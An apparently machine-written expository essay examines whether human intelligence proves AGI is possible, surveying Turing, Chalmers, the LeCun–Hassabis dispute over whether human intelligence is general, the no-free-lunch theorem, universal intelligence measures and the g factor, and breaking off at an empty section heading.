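# Human intelligence as evidence that artificial general intelligence is possible

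## The argument, its premises and its terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with general intelligence, which is the ability to learn and perform well across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about how wide the range has to be. Under the usual standard, a machine counts as AGI if it matches an educated adult across cognitive tasks.

One argument that AGI is possible starts from people. It is an existence proof, a demonstration that something is possible by pointing to an actual instance of it. The argument has four steps:

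1. Humans have general intelligence.
2. Humans differ from one another in general intelligence by degree.
3. A physical organ, the brain, produces it.
4. Natural selection made that organ good enough, not optimal, and did so under limits that machines need not share.

Its defenders draw two conclusions. Conclusion A is that AGI is possible. Conclusion B is that machines can exceed humans in general intelligence.

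Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, set out most of the argument's elements. He proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, and he compared the search for a good child program with evolution. The program's structure corresponded to hereditary material, changes in it to mutation, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped this search would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can look for a change that fixes it. He also admitted to having "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature". The roboticist Hans Moravec (1978) added the comparison with flight in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, an essay he first wrote in 1976. He pointed out that birds, bats and insects had shown heavier-than-air flight to be possible before anyone built an aeroplane,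 and that engineers then far surpassed biological flight within a few decades. The birds correspond to conclusion A and the later aeroplanes to conclusion B. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave the argument numbered premises and separated machines at the human level from machines beyond it. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, traced the argument from Moravec to Chalmers and objected that both had overlooked an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

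### Which steps carry which conclusion

Steps 1 and 3 support conclusion A. If people have general intelligence, it exists, and if an organ made of ordinary matter produces it, it requires nothing beyond physics. This does not yet show that a machine could have it. One could close the gap by calling the brain a machine, but then A was true before anyone built anything, and engineers learn nothing from it. Turing faced this difficulty when he tried to define "machine". He wanted to allow every engineering technique but exclude "men born in the usual manner". He noticed that biologists might one day rear a complete person from a single skin cell, which he would not have called constructing a thinking machine, so he settled on digital computers.

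So A depends on a premise that the four steps leave out, that general intelligence can run in a substrate (a physical material) other than neurons. Turing addressed this with the example of the Analytical Engine, a computer that Charles Babbage planned in the nineteenth century but never finished. It would have used wheels and cards, without electricity. Any digital computer can imitate any other, given enough storage and time, so Babbage's engine could in principle have done anything an electronic computer can. The use of electricity in both nerves and modern computers is therefore a superficial similarity.

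This shows that the material makes no difference among computers. Whether a computer can imitate what a brain does is a separate question. In a 1951 radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing argued that if brains are a sort of machine, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain. He said this assumes that calculation could, in principle, predict what the brain does, which the physicist Arthur Eddington had denied because of quantum indeterminacy. The computer would also need enough storage and speed. Turing guessed that it would have to be at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester computer of his day.

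Philosophers have attacked the substrate premise in different ways. J. R. Lucas argued in 1961, from Gödel's theorem on the limits of formal systems, that humans are more sophisticated than any machine, and Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures. Chalmers replies that if the brain uses special physical processes, engineers could build a device that uses them too, even if it is not a computer in the ordinary sense. This reply defends A, but AGI of that kind would require a new sort of hardware as well as better programs. John Searle and Ned Block object that a system could reproduce human behaviour and still lack understanding or consciousness. Even if they are right, this does not undermine A, because general intelligence in the sense used here depends on what a system can learn and do. The most damaging position is that something nonphysical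 steers the brain and that nobody could build a substitute for it, which amounts to denying step 3. Chalmers thinks the evidence points the other way but does not regard the matter as entirely settled.

Conclusion B depends on steps 2 and 4. Under step 2, one person can be more intelligent than another, so "human level" covers a range. This alone doesn't rule out that the most intelligent people are at the upper limit of possible intelligence. Chalmers records two forms of this objection: people may be as intelligent as any system could be, or they may be at a local peak, with no easy path from minds like theirs to better ones.

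Step 4 answers it with two claims, either of which would be enough. Natural selection may have produced a worse brain than its materials allow. Or it may have built a very good brain for an animal that has to feed it and grow it, in which case a machine on mains power would gain by escaping those limits. Shulman and Bostrom mention higher energy consumption and slower maturation among the drawbacks that can outweigh the benefits of smarter behaviour. Either way, the shortfall has to be in intelligence. The human eye has a blind spot, which the octopus eye lacks because, as Moravec remarks, its optic nerve joins the retina from behind, but correcting that flaw would not make people more intelligent.

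AI could reach the human level without there being a way to take it further. Suppose the first AGI is a brain emulation, a simulation of a human brain close enough to reproduce its patterns of behaviour. Chalmers points out that, beyond a certain point, better emulation does not produce more intelligent systems, so going past the human level would require some other method. Running the emulation faster would not count, because he treats speed and intelligence as independent. He defines human-level AI as at least as intelligent as an average person, the next grade as more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and superintelligence as at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse.

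Real machines are unlikely to reach these grades in order. Shulman and Bostrom thought machines were unlikely to perform at exactly human level in every field, except perhaps through emulation, because software in 2012 already outperformed people in many fields. A machine that matches people in its weakest field will probably be well ahead of them in others. But B is a claim about general intelligence, so superhuman performance in a single field, such as a calculator's speed at multiplication, is no evidence for it.

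### Three senses of "general"

Step 1 is clear only if "general" is clearly defined. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have argued over general intelligence mostly without referring to the literature on human intelligence testing, which already had a definition of it.

In the everyday sense, general intelligence is the breadth that lets one person learn to cook, follow a contract and find the way home in a strange city. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, build on this sense by defining AGI as an AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in versatility and proficiency. They test machines with the kinds of cognitive tests that psychologists give to people, and found that the AI systems of 2025 were narrower than educated people overall but far better at some specific tasks. These systems do not meet the standard, as *Definitional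 alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains, because it requires parity across the full range of abilities. Wide knowledge, for example, cannot compensate for a poor long-term memory.

Psychologists often use "general intelligence" to mean the g factor, a statistical summary of the tendency for people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. It describes a pattern of differences among people in a group.

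Universal intelligence is far more demanding: the ability to do well in every computable environment. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from an informal definition, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned it into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment in the set E of all computable environments, and V is the agent's expected reward in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. Simpler environments get more weight, so one that takes ten extra bits to describe has about a thousandth of the weight. AIXI, a mathematically defined agent that no real computer can run, gets the highest possible score. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore treats the measure as a theoretical definition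 that is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) uses a comparison with physical fitness to argue that human generality is limited. The comparison also helps distinguish breadth, a g factor and universality. Suppose a school tests its pupils at running, swimming and throwing. A pupil who can do all three has breadth. If the good runners also tend to be good swimmers, their scores show a physical g factor. If all the pupils were equally fit, each could still have the same breadth, but there would be no g factor because there would be no differences between pupils for it to summarise. None of the pupils is universally fit, since none could run on the surface of Venus.

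Step 1 of the argument needs breadth. Step 2 usually draws on the g factor or on test scores that reflect it. Neither step needs universal intelligence, though some critics attack the argument by denying that people have it. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis have disagreed publicly over whether human intelligence should be called general. Chollet regards the human intellect as highly specialised. He nonetheless allows that engineers may build systems that cover the human scope and then surpass it, because he sees no prior reason to treat human cognitive efficiency as an upper bound.

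### Differences of degree and the IQ scale

Psychologists usually express differences in general intelligence as IQ, a scale whose average is set by convention at 100 and whose standard deviation is set at 15. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. Computing it means squaring each score's distance from the average, averaging those squares and taking the square root. If people of a given age answer 40 test questions correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 8, then someone who answers 52 correctly is 12 questions, or 1.5 standard deviations, above the average. That person's IQ is about 122 (100 + 1.5 × 15).

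Test makers scale the scores to follow a bell curve, so about 68 per cent of people score between 85 and 115 and about 95 per cent between 70 and 130. Roughly one person in 44 scores above 130, and one in 740 above 145.

An IQ score gives a person's place in a population, not an amount of intelligence. The scale has no true zero, so someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70. If everybody improved equally and the test makers recalibrated the test, the average would still be 100. An IQ of 300 would be more than thirteen standard deviations above the mean, where there are no people to compare anyone with, so the score has no settled meaning for a machine. IQ can support the claim that people differ by degree, but it cannot show whether the distance between an average person and a brilliant one is large or small compared with what is possible.

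Equal steps on a test also need not produce equal steps in what people achieve. Turing compared minds to atomic piles, which sustain a chain reaction above a critical size. He suggested that in most people an idea from outside prompts, on average, less than one further idea and the disturbance dies away, while in a smallish proportion it sets off a whole theory. He called this and a companion analogy "recitations tending to produce belief" and did not claim they were convincing arguments.

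### Three senses of "possible"

A thing is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. A program that correctly decides, for every program, whether it will ever halt is logically impossible. A signal faster than light is logically possible, but physics as currently understood rules it out. A space probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light breaks no physical law, yet nobody can build it today. Conclusions A and B can each be read as a claim about logic, about physics or about what engineers can achieve, and the human example does not support these claims equally.

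Anything that exists must be logically and physically possible, so the existence of people shows that general intelligence in neurons is both. Extending this conclusion to machines also requires the substrate premise. Conclusion B has weaker support, because people cannot be an example of something that exceeds people. It depends on an inference from steps 2 and 4, and Moravec's comparison with aeroplanes makes that inference look safer than it is, since readers already know that aeroplanes outfly birds.

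Engineering possibility needs further premises about human skill, time and resources. Turing separated it from the other kinds of possibility in 1950 by asking whether there are "imaginable" computers that would do well in his test, regardless of what existing ones could do. In the radio talk he compared programming a computer to behave like a brain to writing a treatise about family life on Mars while stranded on a desert island, without enough paper or the knowledge to fill it. Chalmers's conclusion is also about engineering. He expects human-level AI "before long", which he takes to mean within centuries, unless disaster, disinclination or active prevention intervenes.

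People who agree that physics allows human-level machine intelligence can still disagree about what is needed to build it. In the 1970s, Hans Moravec thought the main obstacle was computing power, with machines up to a million times too slow to match the human nervous system at what it does best. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a short reply to his paper, argued that the computers of the day could already reach human-level intelligence if someone programmed them well enough, but that even a billion times the processing power would not guarantee success with the field's current ideas.

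## Whether human intelligence is general

Even the premise that humans have general intelligence, which looks like the safest step in the argument, is disputed. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, denied it on a podcast in late 2025. As The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and its generality is an illusion. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied publicly that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". If LeCun is right, the existence proof relies on an example of something that is not general intelligence.

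### The case that people are specialists

LeCun also co-authored a longer version of this case, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). It examines two reasons for calling humans general. First, an average educated adult can do many kinds of thing, such as planning, moving about and reasoning abstractly. Second, people can train for almost any pursuit, from medicine to plumbing. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that both reasons are circular because they rely on tasks taken from human life, which humans are bound to do well on. A list based on what bats do would include navigating by echo, which most people would fail at.

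On this view, the illusion that human intelligence is general persists because people can't see the limits of their own intelligence. Tasks that mattered for survival feel easy, which is why walking seems simpler than chess even though engineers found chess much easier to automate.

Goldfeder and colleagues also take their main example from chess. Many people regard Magnus Carlsen as the greatest player in history, but the best programs beat him easily, and writing a program that beats him is no longer especially difficult. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it. According to LeCun, humans are bad at chess because strong play requires searching a large tree of possible moves, and people search too slowly and remember too little.

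Carlsen's defeats show that machines can exceed people in one field and that human chess is far from the best possible. They don't show that people lack breadth, because someone can be mediocre at a hundred things and still be able to do all of them. Chollet had already argued that a person who plays chess well must have learned it through a more general ability to acquire skills, since nobody is born knowing chess or predisposed to it in particular. A chess program's strength doesn't support the same inference, because that general ability may have belonged to its engineers. Carlsen's skill is therefore evidence that people can learn things they did not evolve to do.

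LeCun gave a more radical example in an interview, the AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon cut them in a newborn baby and inserted a device that reconnected them in a random but fixed order. The brain would still receive exactly the same information, but the signals would arrive at different places. LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. Neurons in the visual cortex connect mostly to their neighbours, and signals from two adjacent points in the world would now reach neurons that aren't connected to each other.

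Nobody has done this, and LeCun himself calls it a "quasi-mathematical demonstration", but his reasoning about local wiring is plausible. A machine could learn to undo the scrambling, which an infant's visual cortex probably could not do. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so a program could record which fibres tend to be active together, work out which belong side by side, and reconstruct the picture.

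How much this shows about people depends on whether tools count. An adult who understood the problem could write the unscrambling program, or do the calculation very slowly on paper, so the visual cortex may be more specialized than the person as a whole.

Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, assesses humans without tools, or at least without computers. He defines an agent as general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn, so one counterexample is enough to show that humans are not general. He lists several tasks that narrow AI programs could already do in 2020: estimating what a face looks like from a recording of the voice, recovering passwords from the sound of typing, and telling a person's age and smoking status from a photograph of the retina. He thinks no unaided human could learn to do these efficiently. He concludes that human-level AI and AGI are different goals,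 and that a true AGI would already be a superintelligence.

Chollet accepts much of the evidence but not the conclusion. Yampolskiy quotes passages in which Chollet lists tasks that the human mind is poorly suited to, such as planning more than a few years ahead, multiplying ten-digit numbers and reasoning about four-dimensional space. People are fairly good at finding a short route through a set of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest point next. The two problems look almost the same in form, and a system with no preference between them would not have this trouble with only one of them.

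Chollet treats generality as a matter of degree. The lowest level is local generalisation, such as telling cats from dogs in new photographs. The next is broad generalisation, such as making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks across many domains, and in 2019 he thought that only living things could do it. The highest level, universality, would cover every task that anyone could tackle in this universe, and he doesn't think AI researchers should aim for it.

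Chollet calls people general "in a limited sense", a phrase that Goldfeder and colleagues reject as a contradiction in terms. Their objection seems too strict, since a doctor who does not perform heart surgery can still be called a general practitioner without contradiction.

### Hassabis's reply and the Turing machine standard

Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in what it is learning. But he called brains "extremely general", arguing that an architecture like the brain's can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He wrote that brains and today's large AI models are approximate Turing machines. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

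A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of rules. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning that with a suitable program they can carry out any calculation that any other computer can. A system with this power is called Turing-complete.

A person with a pencil and unlimited paper comes close to being Turing-complete, since people can follow a list of instructions one at a time. But this standard is very easy to meet. Babbage's Analytical Engine would have met it if its storage had been unlimited, yet the Engine could do nothing without a program. A Turing-complete machine can run a program for any computable task, but it may have no way of finding that program.

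Speed also matters. Suppose a chess program examines a million positions a second, and a person works through its instructions by hand at one position a minute. The person would need nearly two years without sleep to reproduce one second of the program's play. They could in principle play as well as the program, but in an actual game they would run out of time before making a move.

Hassabis's claim was about learning, which is more than running programs. Taken literally, the claim is false of every computer. The argument goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, and Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) repeat it in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. Suppose a computer program learns by watching a string of zeros and ones and predicting each digit before it appears. Someone can write a second program that runs the learner, reads its prediction and prints the opposite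 digit. The resulting string is computable, but the learner gets every digit wrong, however long it watches. Another learner could predict that string, but the same method produces a new string that defeats that learner too. No computer program can therefore learn every computable pattern, and neither can a brain if a program can imitate it.

Hassabis's claim can still be defended on a weaker reading, in which for each computable task there is some way to set up a system of this kind to do it. This is again Turing-completeness. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that brains meet even this standard, and add that it would hardly matter if they did, because people have limited memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

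The philosopher Kenny Easwaran made a related complaint in February 2026, in the comments under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous. He thinks much talk of general intelligence illegitimately mixes whatever humans have with Turing's idea of universal computation. A universal machine that imitates a cleverer machine usually runs more slowly, and one could say the intelligence lies in the code it was given. Easwaran still thinks people are clearly more general than thermostats, calculators and most bacteria, but he doubts that every pair of systems can be ranked this way. Humans and some animals, or humans and an institution such as a government, may cover different ranges.

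Hassabis had a better argument that doesn't depend on Turing machines. He pointed out how remarkable it is that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. This is hard to reconcile with the claim by Goldfeder and colleagues that people adapt well only within the range of tasks they evolved to address. Designing a jet engine is unlike anything in a hunter-gatherer's life, and if the range is wide enough to include it, calling that range narrow doesn't mean much.

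People who doubt that human intelligence is general could answer that human achievements are a biased sample. People designed chess for people to play, and there is no record of the inventions that humans were unable to think of. This objection is fair for games but weaker for engineering, because people did not choose the laws of aerodynamics to suit their own minds, and an aircraft crashes if its designers get those laws wrong.

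### Holding people and machines to the same standard

Another defence starts from individuals. In a *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that large language models, AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text, already had general intelligence. Erika Johnson's account for the University of California lists four things that Chen and colleagues think general intelligence does not require.

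General intelligence requires breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with more than superficial performance in each. It does not require perfection, since even experts make mistakes in their own subjects. It does not require universality either, because no individual can do every cognitive task. For example, no person can control eight arms independently, as an octopus can. General intelligence also need not work the way a human mind works or exceed human ability.

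This argument is weaker against LeCun than it looks, because Chen and colleagues, in a passage Easwaran quotes, simply assume that humans have general intelligence. They call the opposite view coherent but set it aside as "too disconnected from most AI discourse". They defend a rule of consistency instead, which Chen put to Johnson as "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". The rule is sound whether or not humans have general intelligence, since a critic who says that a machine isn't general because it fails at some tasks must say the same of a person who does.

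Chen and colleagues informally define a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They later dismiss the demand that such a system have a body as human-centred bias. Daniel Story, a commenter on Daily Nous, found this puzzling, because their own definition is human-centred and some human cognitive tasks involve controlling a body. The circularity that Goldfeder and colleagues complain about is a problem here, because anyone who defines general intelligence by what humans do needs a reason for leaving out the human tasks that machines do badly.

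Several replies attacked the comparison of behaviour itself. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in the same discussion, revived an old counterexample of a look-up table that lists a good response to every possible typed conversation. The table would converse as well as an intelligent person, but only the people who filled it in would be intelligent. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the claim of Chen and colleagues to functionalism, the theory that something is a mental state because of the role it plays, whatever it is made of. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, objects that Chen and colleagues reach their conclusion by changing what AGI has historically meant, and that success on individual tasks is not enough to show general intelligence.

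In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that people and language models are not comparable black boxes. He says engineers know that the models work by statistical prediction of text, which explains their behaviour without appeal to intelligence. Nobody has a complete explanation of the human mind, he argues, and the concept of intelligence comes from humans. He does not think AGI is impossible in principle, but he would accept a machine as AGI only if its known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour. This is a strange test, because people would fail it if neuroscience fully explained their behaviour, and any machine whose builders understood it would fail from the start.

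Vannacci and Maudlin both treat human intelligence as the standard case of general intelligence, but they disagree about what else resembles it. Neither supports LeCun's claim that human intelligence is not general.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues, on LeCun's side, also make a mathematical argument that nothing could be fully general. They cite the no-free-lunch theorem, the result that all learning methods perform equally well when their performance is averaged evenly over every possible problem.

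Two bits give four possible inputs: 00, 01, 10 and 11. A yes/no function assigns 0 or 1 to each input, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 such functions. Each function can be written as its four values in order, so 0001 is the function that gives 1 only for 11. Suppose a learner sees the values for 00, 01 and 10, and guesses that the value for 11 is whichever value it has seen more often.

| Values seen for 00, 01, 10 | Guess for 11 | Right if the function is | Wrong if the function is |
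|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0000 | 0001 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0010 | 0011 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0100 | 0101 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0111 | 0110 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1000 | 1001 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1011 | 1010 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1101 | 1100 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1111 | 1110 |

The learner is right for eight functions and wrong for eight. Always guessing the rarer value would swap the last two columns and also score eight, and flipping a coin would score eight on average. Whatever the three values are, exactly two functions fit them, one for each answer, so no learner can score more than eight on average.

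In general, if there are n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and a learner has seen the outputs for m inputs, then k^(n−m) functions fit what it has seen. For any other input, each of the k possible outputs is correct in k^(n−m−1) of those functions. Ebtekar and colleagues give an example with the whole numbers from 0 to 18 as both inputs and outputs. The function returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Nearly everyone expects it to return 0 for 0, but about 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations, and equal numbers of them return each of the 19 possible outputs for 0.

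Ebtekar and colleagues show that experience with earlier problems doesn't help if every sequence of problems is equally likely, because learning how to learn is just another learning problem. This undermines Yampolskiy's remark that an AI able to choose among many algorithms would escape the theorem, since a rule for choosing an algorithm is itself an algorithm.

The same limit applies to evolution. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each with one fixed function in its genes. Every creature that answers the day's question incorrectly dies. After three days, the survivors have answered all three questions correctly, but if the original population contained every function in equal numbers, they do no better than chance on the fourth day.

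The theorem therefore applies to people, to evolution and to every machine. It rules out success only when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight, and the problems people face in the real world are not distributed that way. In the table, an equal weighting counts each patternless function as much as each orderly one. As the number of inputs grows, patternless functions soon outnumber all the others.

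### Favouring simple environments

Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence gives simpler environments more weight instead of averaging evenly over all of them. Each environment's weight is 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of its shortest program, so each extra bit halves the weight. Some uneven weighting is unavoidable here because there are infinitely many computable environments, and giving them all the same positive weight would make the total infinite.

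We can see how this escapes the theorem by treating each of the 16 functions as an environment that gives a reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the learner has seen 0, 0, 0. The functions that fit are 0000 ("always 0") and 0001 ("1 only if both bits are 1"). If, for illustration, the shortest program for the first is two bits long and the shortest for the second is five, their weights are 1/4 and 1/32, a ratio of eight to one. A learner that guesses 0 then gets eight-ninths of the available reward and one that guesses 1 gets one-ninth, whereas the two tied under the even average.

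So a single agent can do better than others across all computable environments taken together, provided that simple environments count for more. But someone has to choose what counts as simple, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In a language that needed two bits for "1 only if both bits are 1" and five bits for "always 0", the learner that guesses 1 would win by the same margin.

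Defenders of the measure usually reply that any general-purpose language can imitate any other using a translation program of fixed length, so the choice of language matters less as the environments become more complex. But that program can be long compared with the problem. Ebtekar and colleagues, including Hutter, who co-developed the original measure, admit that almost any preference can pass as a preference for simplicity in some language. Easwaran, writing from outside the field, likewise objects that the agent Legg and Hutter call universal does best under one particular distribution of problems, and he sees little reason to think that any distribution is objectively correct.

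Ebtekar and colleagues respond by giving up on absolute simplicity. They favour predictions that come from short programs with access to all the information a learner already has. They prove that another method can beat this ideal method by a large margin only if its code contains additional information about the data. The ideal method is not computable, so no brain or machine can follow it exactly. And because which programs count as short depends on what the learner already has, the method provides no neutral scale for comparing a human with a machine.

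Animals and machines succeed at learning, which would be an extraordinary coincidence if every function were equally likely. That success is the evidence that the real world favours short programs, since nothing above proves it. Chollet similarly calls the universe a specialised environment because of its laws of physics.

This changes how to interpret LeCun's example of the scrambled optic nerve. The local wiring of the visual cortex in effect builds in the assumption that neighbouring points in a scene are related. A brain without that assumption could handle scrambled vision as easily as normal vision, but it would probably need far more experience to learn either. Learning requires some specialisation of this sort. The brain is specialised for a world with regularities, which is compatible with being general within such a world.

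Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a specialist will beat it. They say the AI that folds proteins should not be the AI that folds laundry. This argument assumes that every task needs its own share of energy. But tasks often have a common structure, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several together can then help, though it can also harm performance when the tasks compete. The best protein folder may well always be a specialist, but this would not stop a generalist from matching an educated adult, who is not the best in the world at either task.

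### Counting functions

LeCun's remaining argument compares what a brain can compute with everything there is to compute. He treats the optic nerve as a million fibres that are each either on or off. The number of possible input patterns is then 2^1,000,000, a number with about 301,000 digits. A yes/no function assigns one of two answers to every pattern, so the number of functions is

$$2^{\,2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$$

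In the AI Podcast interview, LeCun gives the number of functions as 2^1,000,000, but that is the number of patterns. The error understates his case, since the number of functions is far larger. He says the visual cortex can compute only a tiny fraction of these functions, so "we are ridiculously specialized". Goldfeder and colleagues repeat the argument in 2026 for the whole brain.

The premise is true, but it is also true of any computer that could be built. A machine with N bits of storage has at most 2^N possible configurations, and each computes at most one function. To be able to compute every function LeCun has in mind, it would need at least 2^1,000,000 bits. The observable universe contains very roughly 10^80 atoms. A computer that stored one bit on every atom could still be configured to compute only a vanishingly small share of those functions.

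Every finite machine can cover only a tiny fraction of all functions, so this limit doesn't distinguish humans from a possible AGI. If it makes humans "ridiculously specialized", the same description applies to every system that anyone could build.

Nearly all of the missing functions have no description shorter than a complete list of their values, which would not fit in the universe. Nobody could state such a task, set it as a test or have a use for the answer. LeCun comes close to saying this when he compares the things people cannot perceive to the exact position and motion of every molecule in a gas, which physicists summarise as heat. He adds that those motions may have strong structure that humans are not equipped to notice. Such structure would be a real limit on human generality, because a machine might detect it, but counting functions gives no reason to think that it exists.

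### What each definition implies for AGI

Whether people are general, and whether a machine could be, depends on which of these standards is in use.

| What "general" means | Do people qualify? | Could a machine qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Doing almost all the cognitive tasks that people do | Yes, by definition | Yes, if intelligence can run in another substrate |
| Learning new tasks across a wide but limited range | Yes, to a high degree | Yes, on the same condition, and perhaps to a higher degree |
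| Running any program, given enough time and memory | Roughly | Ordinary computers already do, apart from their limited memory |
| Learning anything that any other agent can learn | No | No finite machine can, because a larger one could learn more |
| Doing well in every computable environment | No | No |

The charge of circularity is correct about the top row. If general intelligence means doing what people do, then "humans have general intelligence" is true by definition and tells us nothing new. But this barely weakens the argument for AGI. The argument requires that an educated adult's abilities exist and that a physical organ produces them, and both are true whether or not we call those abilities "general". The argument depends mainly on step 3 and the premise about substrates.

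The second row avoids this circularity because it concerns how far a learner gets with tasks that played no part in shaping it. Chollet notes that people today handle situations that no human met during the species' evolution. This could have turned out otherwise. It is also a more interesting basis for the argument, since it means that one learning system can learn many subjects without a separate evolved mechanism for each.

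The fourth row gives the literal form of Yampolskiy's standard. Elsewhere he softens it by limiting AGI to whatever is efficiently learnable. A real machine might meet that standard, but he doesn't say how efficient the learning has to be. Humans don't meet either version, so their existence can't show that AGI is possible. Someone arguing that it is possible has to extrapolate from humans, as the argument for conclusion B does.

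LeCun accepts both conclusions in different terms. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a discussion of his views, quotes him as expecting machines to "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent". He told his podcast interviewer that "human-level intelligence" would be an acceptable term. Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI as a goal with superhuman adaptable intelligence, meaning a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. This goal is more demanding than AGI in the usual sense. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills, and they leave it to others to define "useful".

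Researchers still disagree about what engineers can learn from the human example. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Chollet describes two possibilities. If universal intelligence exists and the brain implements it, then AI research has a definite end point, and reverse-engineering the brain could be the shortest way to reach it. If human intelligence is instead a broad but ad hoc ability that works on the problems humans care about and not much else, the brain contains no single algorithm to copy, and researchers have to decide for themselves which range of tasks a machine should cover.

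## What differences in human intelligence measure and what causes them

Step 2 of the argument, that people differ in general intelligence by degree, relies mainly on mental tests and on the g factor, which the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 after finding positive correlations between different tests. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together. It is 0 when there is no linear relationship, 1 when the relationship is perfect, and negative when one score falls as the other rises. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between human cognitive tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. A child who is good at maths is more likely than other children to be good with words too. Hsu (2014), in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, mentions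 the opposite folk belief, that such a child is probably not so good with words.

### How the g factor is extracted

Suppose a large group of people takes tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and mental rotation, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. A statistician first puts the three tests on a common scale by subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation. The correlations then form a table:

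$$R=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5&0.5\\0.5&1&0.5\\0.5&0.5&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The next step is to find the first principal component, the weighted combination of tests on which people differ most. Every pair of tests has the same correlation, so the three tests get equal weights. Multiplying R by the column (1, 1, 1) gives 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 in every row, which is the same column doubled. The multiplier, 2, is the component's eigenvalue, and it equals the variance along that component. Each test contributes a variance of 1, so the total is 3 and the first component accounts for two thirds of it. The other two components have eigenvalues of 0.5 each.

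The two-thirds share is high partly because the example has only three tests. If k tests all correlate at r, the first component's share of the variance is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k, so ten tests correlating at 0.5 would give 55 per cent. Even three unrelated tests would give 33 per cent, because each of the three components would account for an equal share. Factor analysis in the strict sense, which excludes variance specific to each test, gives 50 per cent in the example. For real test batteries, psychologists report figures between about 40 and 60 per cent.

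A person's g score loses information because it summarizes several results in one number. Someone who is one standard deviation above average on all three tests gets the same score as someone who is two above on vocabulary, average on arithmetic and one above on rotation. The summary is fairly stable across tests, though estimates vary. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* cites research in which g factors from independently built test batteries correlated above 0.95, while Hsu gives a correlation of 0.7 to 0.8 for the various definitions in use.

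Adding 20 points to everyone's score on every test would not change the correlations, the eigenvalue or the g factor, because each person would be exactly as far from the new average as from the old one. If everyone had identical abilities, g would disappear, just as a general fitness factor would among equally fit school pupils, but nobody would lose any ability.

A group can also have a strong g factor when none of its members has broad abilities. In a shop full of pocket calculators, some with faster chips than others, the ones that add quickly would also multiply and divide quickly. The calculators would therefore have a strong g factor, even though they can only do arithmetic. Researchers have also reported g factors in mice, dogs, orangutans and deer. A g factor therefore does not by itself show that any individual has the breadth that step 1 requires.

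### What could produce the correlations

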